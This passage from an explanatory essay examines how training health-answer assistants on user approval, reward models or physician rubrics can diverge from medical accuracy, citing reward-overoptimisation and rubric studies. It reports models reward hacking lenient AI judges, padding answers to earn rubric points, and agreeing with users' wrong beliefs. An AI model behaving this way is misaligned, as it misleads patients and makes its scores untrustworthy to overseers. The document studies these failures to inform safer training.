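A single correlation for all health questions would hide the difference between questions where the answer users like is right and those where it is wrong. Suppose approval has a correlation of +0.3 with accuracy on 90% of questions and −0.3 on the other 10%, where users tend to prefer less accurate answers. Best-of-16 selection, which keeps the draft with the highest approval, would raise accuracy by 0.53 standard deviations on the 90% and lower it by the same amount on the 10%. Average accuracy would still rise by 0.42, so anyone who checked only the average would see a clear success. With 100 drafts, the average gain would grow to 0.60 and the loss on the 10% to 0.75.

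The share of dangerous answers follows the same pattern. If we define a dangerous answer as one whose accuracy is more than two standard deviations below average, 2.3% of answers are dangerous before selection. Under the same illustrative assumptions, best-of-16 reduces this to about 0.5% on most questions but raises it to about 6% on conflicting ones. The overall rate falls to about 1%, but around six in ten of the remaining dangerous answers are to conflicting questions, which make up only a tenth of all questions.

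Shapira and colleagues found this kind of split in existing reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's reply, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Best-of-n selection then made the assistant agree more on those questions and less on the rest, as the theory predicts, so the same reward model can push an assistant towards the truth on some questions and away from it on others. The questions came from general-knowledge tests, so the percentages don't measure how often ratings and accuracy conflict on health questions.

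### From different sources to drafts of one answer

The correlation of −0.09 comes from articles by different publishers on different subjects. It could be quite different among the drafts that best-of-n selection compares, which one assistant writes in reply to one question.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows that ranking answers to the same question and ranking answers across questions are separate abilities. If a reward model adds the same amount to the score of every answer about chest pain, those answers keep their order and best-of-n selects the same one, but they rank higher against answers to other questions. In one comparison, the reward model that was slightly better at ranking pairs of answers to the same question (76.1% correct against 75.3%) was worse at picking the best 30% of answers from all the questions together. Its selection was rated 0.12 points lower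 on a scale from 0 to 4.

The overall correlation between approval and accuracy could be misleading. In one of the datasets that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used, 26% of the variation in ratings was between questions and the rest was among answers to the same question. If that split held for both approval and accuracy, an overall correlation of −0.09 could combine a correlation of −0.63 between questions with one of +0.1 within questions. People might approve more of answers on topics where the assistant is weak, while still preferring its more accurate answers to each question. In that case, best-of-16 selection would raise accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations instead of lowering it by 0.16.

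The error could also be in the opposite direction, so we can't even tell from the retweet studies whether selecting drafts by approval would help or harm.

### When optimisation breaks the correlation

The illustrative model also assumes that the correlation holds at every level of approval. In practice, a score that predicts accuracy for ordinary answers can fail to do so for the rare answers that score highest, and training selects for those answers.

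*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiment. Like the MIT team later, the researchers treated a large reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized answers more strongly for a small model's score, that score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, which selects the highest-scoring of n drafts, the true gain followed the formula d(α − βd), where α and β are fitted constants. Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the original model usually writes, and it grows slowly with n. The formula implies that the gain peaks at some distance and is gone at twice that distance. If the peak came at 16 drafts, for example, the gain would last until about 4,200 drafts. Best-of-n therefore leaves a fairly wide margin for error, but reinforcement learning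 moves a model much further from where it started.

Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike any the small model had learned from. More training data reduced the problem. Independent, normally distributed noise in the small model's score can't explain the fall, because it would only make the true score rise more slowly than expected.

But more data would not solve the problem with health ratings. The experiment measured the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from. Gao and colleagues noted that it did not measure the gap between those labels and what people actually want. For thumbs-ups on medical answers, that gap includes the difference between approval and accuracy. Even if a company's reward model predicted thumbs-ups perfectly under any amount of optimisation, training with it could still produce inaccurate answers.

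In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) later proved that under best-of-n the true score can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The pattern depends on which answers the proxy score gets wrong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy score that is wrong by the same amount for every answer still ranks them perfectly. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy score disagree with the true score on only the top 5% of answers. With about 50 or more drafts, a more cautious rule that did not always take the top-scoring answer achieved a true score 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n.

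An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has just three possible answers, which makes the mechanism easy to follow.

| Answer | How often the model writes it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between the proxy and true quality is 0.88, far higher than anyone has found between approval and accuracy in medicine. Yet the bad answer has the highest proxy score, so best-of-n picks it whenever it appears. Average quality is 0.74 without selection. It rises to 0.84 with four drafts, which rarely include the bad answer, but falls to 0.76 with 16 drafts and 0.47 with 100.

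The outcome depends largely on how extreme the errors in the proxy, here user ratings, can be. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) showed that if quality and error are jointly normal, and quality varies more than error, selecting harder on the proxy keeps improving quality. It also gave a case where selecting harder drives quality towards its minimum, because the error is heavy-tailed (very large errors are much more common than under a normal curve) and the largest errors fall on the worst answers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had already distinguished the case where further optimisation is useless from the case where it is harmful. For health answers, the harmful case would require a few answers that users like far more than any others for the same reason that makes them wrong, which might include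 telling someone that they can safely stop a treatment they hate.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports such a breakdown in several simulations. In the medical one, a program chose insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, using a proxy that put the cost of insulin first. Under ordinary dosing, this proxy was correlated with the patients' health. When the researchers trained the program on it without restraint, the health score fell from −72,600 to −599,000. In their chatbot experiment, a larger reward model again stood in for the true reward. The true score fell from 16.37 to 9.16 with unrestrained training, but rose to 16.94 when they penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour.

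They also proved a lower limit on how much the true score can change, given the correlation and the amount of drift. If we apply their result to best-of-n and assume only that approval scores follow a normal curve, a company would need a correlation of at least 0.42 for four drafts, 0.76 for 16 and 0.93 for 100 to be certain of not reducing average accuracy. These are worst-case figures, and a weaker correlation will often do no harm. But no correlation reported for health ratings comes close to 0.76, so a company could not prove safety from the correlation alone.

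Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the damage. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unusual answers, and in its tests more drafts then kept helping. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against a set of plausible proxies sufficiently correlated with the true reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) showed that the standard penalty for drifting from the original model can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. These methods mainly protect against scores that fail on unfamiliar answers. If users prefer the wrong answer among ordinary ones, staying close to the original model slows the harm, but training still pushes the model toward wrong answers.

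### Measuring the correlation

A company could replace the assumed numbers with measured ones by collecting several draft answers to each real health question and scoring them with its approval reward model instead of asking patients to rate them. Physicians would score the same drafts for accuracy. The reward model can score any draft, including those too dangerous to show patients, and training optimizes for its scores.

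With 200 questions and 16 drafts of each, physicians would have 3,200 answers to score. If the correlation is weak, this would estimate the average within-question correlation to about ±0.04, which is enough to distinguish −0.09 from zero. If only 20 of the questions were conflicting, the margin for those would be about ±0.11, so the company should include many more of them. It should also have several physicians score some of the same drafts, because random disagreement among physicians would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

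Because the drafts with the highest approval matter most, the company would need to plot accuracy against approval up to the level that training selects, not just measure the average correlation. Sixteen drafts per question give little information about the top 1%, so some questions would need hundreds. Physicians could score the few drafts with the highest approval and a random sample of the rest. Khalaf and colleagues use such paired scores to calculate how many drafts to generate before the true score starts to fall. If accuracy fell from the start on questions where it conflicts with approval, the right number would be one, so the company would not select by approval on those questions.

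The company could use the same physicians' scores to measure how strongly its expert score correlates with accuracy and with approval, the other two numbers it needs to set the weight. It would have to repeat these measurements after training, because the new model writes different drafts and the old correlations may not hold for them. It should also check the reward model against new user ratings, in case the reward model doesn't capture something users care about.

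## What other feedback could health answers be trained on?

The best-developed alternative to engagement signals is a rubric, a list of criteria, usually set by physicians, that a person or an AI model uses to score an answer. Rubrics measure medical content much more directly than clicks do. But in two experiments from 2026, small models trained on rubric scores wrote longer answers, and AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained models' answers. Patients' later health would be a better target, but companies can rarely observe it. Ratings from the public and users' own comments add some information, but they can't reveal errors that the people giving feedback haven't noticed.

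| Feedback | What it measures | Cost | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician rubrics | Whether an answer contains what physicians think it should | Hours of physicians' time per question | Training experiments, mostly on small models with AI judges | Extra material can make up for a missing warning |
| Later outcomes | What happened to the patient | Long follow-up and access to records | Simulations outside medicine | Sicker people get more urgent advice and still do worse |
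| Agreement between opposed groups | What people with different views both accept | Many raters for each answer | Notes on COVID-19 vaccine posts | Mistakes that both groups share |
| Users' follow-up messages | Whether the user noticed a problem | Low | General chat and simulated users | Errors the user can't see |
| Approval in a limited role | Clarity, tone and noticed failures | Low, plus physicians' review time | Little direct evidence | Relies on a separate accuracy check |

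### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the best-known collection of physician rubrics for health conversations. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI built it. 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, most of them generated by AI models. The median conversation has 11 criteria. Each criterion is worth points, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it shouldn't. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, decides which criteria the answer meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the most the answer could have earned.

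An invented rubric for the man whose chest goes tight on the stairs shows how the scoring works, and how it can go wrong.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to get an urgent doctor's appointment | 10 | Yes | No |
| Tells him when to call an ambulance | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains what angina is | 4 | No | Yes |
| Suggests keeping a record of the symptoms | 4 | No | Yes |
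| Gives advice on smoking and diet | 4 | No | Yes |
| Blames stress without mentioning the heart | −8 | No | No |
| **Score** | | **60%** | **67%** |

The long answer scores higher even though it doesn't include advice to see a doctor. Giving more points for recommending an appointment would fix this case, but with dozens of criteria, an answer can make up for a missed one in many ways.

An average score can also hide unreliable answers. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower. OpenAI measured the worst case by taking the lowest-scoring of several answers to each question. A patient usually sees only one answer, which could be the lowest-scoring one.

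OpenAI also released two subsets of HealthBench. According to *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026), one covers 34 important criteria that several physicians had validated, and the other covers the cases that were hardest for models. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), the successor, HealthBench Professional, contains 525 cases and adjusts scores for answer length. Its questions come from clinicians, so it is a weaker test of what an assistant should tell a worried patient.

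### Training on rubric scores

Physician-written rubrics are expensive. Zheng and colleagues built a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. A physician spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case, and another spent two to four hours reviewing it. The work took 35,000 to 40,000 hours in total and reportedly cost about 1.6 million yuan, or 640 yuan per case.

Researchers therefore often have AI models write the rubrics for training. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which models scored 35.9 on HealthBench after training on rubrics written with reference answers, and 32.0 when the rubrics were written without them. *Health-SCORE* (2026) cuts costs by using general criteria that apply to many questions, and models trained this way performed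 about as well as those trained on criteria that humans wrote for each question. But *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites evidence that rubrics written by models still differ from those written by experts.

Scores usually go up in these experiments, but the answers don't always improve. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 12,500 medical questions, using another model to judge whether its answers met each criterion. A panel of three stronger models then checked the judge's decisions.

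Answers could easily earn undeserved points from a weak judge. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of the judge's newly awarded points early in training and 65% by the end. The judge often gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or merely touched on the right topic. For example, an answer that only mentioned emergencies might get credit for explaining when to call an ambulance. *MetaRubric* (2026) similarly found that judges gave high scores for medical information that was missing from the answer.

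With a stronger judge, the panel rejected only 15% to 21% of new points, and this share did not grow. But the trained model got worse in other ways. The panel's three models preferred its answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

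Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused much of this. About 90% of the points rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% depended on it being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone. In HealthBench, which physicians wrote, the same shares are less lopsided, at 76% and 22.5%.

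*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether adding up the points was also to blame. After rubric training, a small model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the criteria physicians most widely agreed on, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told only that a baby had a fever, the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to see a doctor in a long text.

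The researchers then grouped the criteria so that a group earned points only if the answer met every criterion in it. In the chest-pain example, grouping the appointment criterion with the ambulance criterion would leave the short answer at 60% and lower the long one to 40%. Grouping the criteria without rewording them raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. A fuller version, which also cancelled a group's points for failures such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8. Asking the judge for a single score on the whole checklist did about as well (36.7). Just limiting the length of the answers barely helped (27.1).

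None of these methods matched the untrained model's score of 54.1. Training the model to copy example answers raised the score to 66.3. This method also scored higher than rubric training on HealthBench (35.1 versus 31.9), but it lost more points on a medical exam (5.7 versus 2.6). Writing good examples may therefore be a safer use of experts' time than scoring answers, at least for small models.

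Both experiments used AI judges to decide which answers were better, and no patients or physicians compared the final models. The models were also much smaller than commercial assistants, which companies train on several kinds of feedback at once. The results are good evidence that a model can exploit a medical rubric, but they don't show how much this happens in ChatGPT or Claude.

### Physicians' disagreements and mistakes

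Physicians don't always agree on whether an answer meets a criterion. Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians judge the same 82,500 criteria and measured agreement with macro-F1, where 1 is perfect agreement and guessing would score about 0.5. Agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, depending on which model had written the answers. Many of the disagreements were about answers that sounded reasonable but only implied when to seek emergency help or when a drug would be unsafe. Patients need those points to be explicit, so the physicians disagreed on some of the most important criteria.

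A small AI judge trained on physicians' decisions agreed more with the two groups (0.84 and 0.81) than they agreed with each other on average (0.77). Individual physicians make random errors, and a model trained on thousands of their decisions can average out many of them. It will still learn any mistake that most physicians make, so its higher agreement doesn't make it a better doctor.

Shared mistakes become a bigger problem when the assistant is more accurate than the physicians who score it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard published cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80%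 and 47%.

If one of these physicians marked every diagnosis they disagreed with as wrong, they would mostly be penalising correct answers. Assuming the physician and the system make errors independently, only the system would be right in 53% of the hard cases, and only the physician in 6%. So when exactly one of them was right, it would be the system about nine times out of ten. That share would be even higher if they tended to find the same cases difficult.

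This calculation is pessimistic because specialists usually handle cases this hard, and checking a proposed diagnosis is easier than finding it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also points out that the simulation did not establish outcomes for patients, and that Microsoft planned a hospital study. But expert feedback was already reaching its limits in 2025. OpenAI found that physicians could improve on answers from its September 2024 models, as scored by HealthBench, but not on those from its April 2025 models.

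Zheng and colleagues found something similar when they asked physicians to answer 285 of their cases. The physicians' answers met an average of 10 of the 30 criteria, or 34%, while 11 AI models met between 40% and 52% across the full set of cases. Physicians graded the human answers and a stricter AI judge graded the models, so the gap may be larger. But busy doctors write short answers, and these rubrics reward explicit detail, so the result doesn't show that the doctors would have given their patients worse care.

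One option is to score answers against facts established after the question was asked, such as a diagnosis later confirmed by biopsy. Physicians would then write the scoring criteria knowing the result. This would work for many diagnostic questions, but not for questions about how long someone should wait before seeing a doctor, because the answer depends on how much risk is acceptable.

### Feedback after the consequences

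Users often approve of bad advice because its consequences come later. One solution is to ask them again once they know what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested an easier method, hindsight simulation, in which raters see a plausible account of what happened to someone who followed an assistant's advice before they rate it. For example, a shopping assistant that hides a product's missing feature may please the customer only until they get the product home.

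Researchers have tested hindsight ratings, which are given after seeing how the advice turned out, on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Models trained on these ratings served users better than models trained on immediate ratings, and the method helped even when an AI model had simulated the outcomes. The main reason is that misleading advice is less likely to earn a high rating if people see the outcome before they rate it.

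Hindsight simulation is harder to use in medicine because the simulator has to predict the course of the disease correctly. If the AI model simulating the outcome attributes the man's chest tightness to stress, it will probably describe him feeling better after a few breathing exercises. Hindsight simulation reduces the reward for persuasive advice, but it can't add medical knowledge that the simulator lacks. A simulator built from real patients' histories might work better, but none of the experiments tested one.

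Real outcomes avoid this problem, but they are slow to appear and mostly rare. Suppose good advice about chest tightness lowers the risk of a heart attack over the next year from 4% to 2%. Reliably detecting even this very large benefit would take about 1,100 people in each group and a year of follow-up, for just one kind of question. The company also couldn't ethically assign people to get the worse advice.

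Unless advice is randomly assigned, health outcomes can make good advice look harmful. A good assistant tells people with dangerous symptoms to seek urgent care and reassures those with minor ones. If 5% of the first group and 1% of the second later have a heart attack, a model trained directly on these outcomes could learn that reassurance is safer. Researchers would have to adjust for how ill people were at the start, and a short chat contains little information about that.

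Outcomes are also private, and OpenAI doesn't train its foundation models on the medical records that users link. A company could instead message users a few weeks later to ask whether they saw a doctor and what the doctor found. This would be fairly cheap and would catch many errors that users couldn't have noticed at first. But people who died or became seriously ill would be the least likely to reply, so the worst advice could be missing from the data.

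### Asking the public a better question

People retweet for many reasons, but researchers can ask them directly about one thing, such as trust. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, asked about 1,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. When the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the public's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

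That is far higher than any correlation between engagement and quality in the studies of health posts. The difference is partly due to the task, because the list included obvious fake news sites and averaging hundreds of ratings removes most of the random error. People also tended to distrust good outlets they had never heard of. Health sources are likely to be harder to judge, because a wellness company can look as professional as a hospital.

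Trust ratings could help an assistant choose which sites to cite. They would do much less to improve what it writes, because they measure how authoritative a source is, and an assistant can draw the wrong conclusion from an excellent source. The same limit applies to platform rules that favour recognised medical publishers.

X's Community Notes programme asks people to judge specific claims. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful each note is. X does not simply count the positive ratings. Its software looks for notes that people like even though they usually disagree with each other, using a model that is roughly:

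rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's general appeal + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates all these numbers from past ratings, without using any data on people's politics. The last term accounts for people liking notes that match their views. X shows a note publicly if its general appeal, meaning the support that shared views don't explain, is high enough.

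Suppose 600 raters lean one way and 400 lean the other. One note gets positive ratings from 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller, for a total of 580. Another gets positive ratings from 55% of each group, for a total of 550. The first note would rank higher by number of likes, but the second would rank higher under the Community Notes model.

Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, checked 205 of these notes from the programme's first year. About 97% were entirely accurate, and about half cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies. This is encouraging, because likes on posts about vaccines would mostly measure which side had more supporters. But the notes may be accurate simply because the volunteers who write them are careful, so to find out how much the agreement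 rule contributed, we would also need to know the accuracy of notes that failed to win agreement.

The method would need changes to work for an assistant. In a private chat, only one person sees each answer, so nobody else can agree or disagree with it. A company would have to show the same anonymised answers to a panel. It would also need to know which differences between people matter. For antibiotics, the difference that matters may be between people who want a prescription and people who don't, and both groups could have the same mix of political views.

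Requiring agreement between groups also removes only the biases that differ between them. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with chest tightness, requiring the two halves to agree would stop an assistant from earning extra approval by telling each person what they wanted to hear. But both answers were equally popular overall, so this would not identify the right one. And if nearly everyone believes that antibiotics cure colds, even groups that usually disagree will approve of the same wrong answer.

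### What users' comments can reveal

Users' follow-up messages contain more information than clicks, but most are not feedback. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from real chatbot conversations. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

WildReward is a reward model trained on users' messages, which were sorted into five levels from outright rejection to clear satisfaction. Dropping the unclear messages left 186,000 examples. The model did as well as or better than several reward models trained on people's direct comparisons of answers. On one test of choosing correct answers, its larger version scored 65.6%, compared with 60.6% to 64.4% for the others. So users' comments carry some information about correctness, although none of the tests focused on health.

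The most important result for medicine concerns complaints about correct answers. Users sometimes object when a chatbot properly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used an AI model to find and relabel 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. Without this correction, the smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

A doctor's refusal to prescribe antibiotics for a cold could lead to the same kind of complaint. A filter built for dangerous requests probably wouldn't catch that complaint, because the assistant hasn't refused to help. The filter would need medical information, such as the fact that antibiotics don't work on colds, and a company that had this information could use it to score the answer's accuracy directly.

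WildReward also treats some follow-up questions as positive feedback, because they show interest. That is reasonable in general chat, but someone who believes a false health answer may well ask more about it, and the question would then count in that answer's favour.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied a different problem, that people are often polite about failure. In the experiments, small models did a task many times a day with simulated users. Each night, they trained on the attempts that a separate model, the judge, had rated successful based on the user's reaction. When a user thanked a shopping assistant for trying and left without buying anything, an early version of the judge counted this as a success. Three of the five assistants trained on this judge's decisions stopped completing purchases after the first night.

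An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result and, if not, ignored the reaction. In a test on recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of those in which users politely complained or gave up as success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. For two weeks, four of the five assistants trained with the improved judge did nearly as well as those trained on the true outcomes. They then slowly got worse. The reason is unclear, though they were learning from only about two attempts a day.

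The judge failed when users couldn't see whether the task had succeeded. In a customer service simulation, a customer might ask to cancel some flights and sincerely thank the assistant, without knowing that the bookings hadn't changed. The judge interpreted the thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. The share of test tasks completed by the larger of two models fell from 23% to 4%.

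Patients are usually in the same position as that customer. The man who thanks an assistant for telling him that it's just stress is sincere, so reading his message more carefully won't reveal his heart disease. Neither WildReward nor Kongsilp's judge can detect an error that the user hasn't noticed. WildReward might learn from one user's correction and apply it to others, but only if some users notice that kind of error.

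Kongsilp advises trusting a user's verdict only when the user could check the result. In health, users can check important things such as whether the assistant remembered an allergy, answered their question, or gave instructions they could follow, but they usually can't check a diagnosis or a dose.

### Limited uses of approval

A company can keep thumbs-down clicks out of training and use them to choose which conversations physicians review. How well this works depends on how often people reject wrong answers. In the study of GPT-3's answers to medical questions, lay raters rejected 13% of the inaccurate answers and 5% of the accurate ones. If users' thumbs-downs followed the same pattern and 5% of an assistant's answers were inaccurate, about 12% of the rejected answers would be inaccurate. Physicians reviewing the rejected answers would therefore find errors more than twice as fast as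 in a random sample.

But 87% of the inaccurate answers would get no thumbs-down, so physicians would also need to review a random sample. The review could usefully include some answers that users liked, especially answers to questions that hinted at what the user wanted to hear, such as "it's just stress, isn't it?"

Ratings could also be used to train only clarity and tone, which users can judge. But if users are just asked whether an answer was clear, they may rate a welcome answer as clearer, and an assistant could get better ratings by dropping complicated warnings. A safer method would be to have the assistant rewrite a physician-approved answer in several styles and check that each version keeps every important point. Users would then choose between versions with the same medical content, so their preferences could affect only how the assistant explains it.

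A company could also count approval only after an answer has passed an accuracy check. This is stricter than adding the two scores together, because popularity can't make up for an error. Meta already gives user reactions a secondary role for its AI characters. Nie and colleagues used them there only to help rank sample answers.

The accuracy check has to be very good, because selecting by approval favours the errors the check misses. Suppose 20% of an assistant's drafts are wrong, the check catches 90% of those and passes every correct draft, and users always prefer a wrong draft that gets through. Picking at random from the drafts that pass would give a wrong answer about 2.4% of the time. Writing four drafts and picking the most popular one that passes would raise this to about 8%, and writing 16 would raise it to about 28%. Real users don't always prefer wrong answers, but on questions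 where they often do, a company should either compare very few drafts or ignore approval.

### Why patients' views still matter

Removing patients' reactions would also lose information that physicians don't have. The 11,000-character reply about a baby's fever came from a model trained on rubric scores. A frightened parent would probably have stopped reading it after a few lines, and a thumbs-down from that parent would have been a useful warning that the training had gone wrong.

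Patients also know whether they can afford a medicine, get time off work for a scan or tolerate a side effect. Some medical decisions depend on what the patient wants. An older man with severe pain may prefer a lower dose that leaves him alert enough to talk to his grandchildren, even if a higher dose would control the pain better. A rubric that gives points only for the stronger treatment would give too low a score to an answer recommending the dose he prefers.

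Physicians can include some of this. The general criteria that guided the Chinese physicians cover a patient's finances, work, family duties and tolerance for risk. But physicians would be guessing at what matters most to a patient, and they often write for readers who know more than most patients. In the GPT-3 study, people understood the doctors' answers less well than the AI's.

Patients could help write the rubrics. A group of people with angina, for example, could decide that an answer should begin with what to do now, explain how soon "urgent" is, and suggest what to say if the receptionist offers an appointment in three weeks. Physicians would check that each criterion is medically sound. This would use patients' considered views on what makes an answer useful, without asking them to judge a diagnosis they can't check.

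### What health assistants' makers report

OpenAI has described its checks in the most detail, including physician reviews and automated monitors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that OpenAI now also penalises longer answers when it reports HealthBench scores. The penalty makes it harder to score well by adding text, but the paper also found that shortening answers alone did little to fix a model trained on a flawed rubric.

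Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* reports that the company's health work involves hundreds of clinicians and external reviewers. Microsoft expects a model it is developing with the Mayo Clinic to improve Copilot Health, its health assistant. Its processes have also been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. The standard covers how an organisation identifies and handles risks, so a certified company's assistant can still give wrong answers.

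These descriptions show that both companies use expert review, but the number of physicians doesn't show how their judgements affect training. Physicians might review answers only before a release, or their scores might shape every training update. To judge the risk from engagement signals, outsiders would need to know how much weight user approval gets on health questions and whether an accuracy score can outweigh it.
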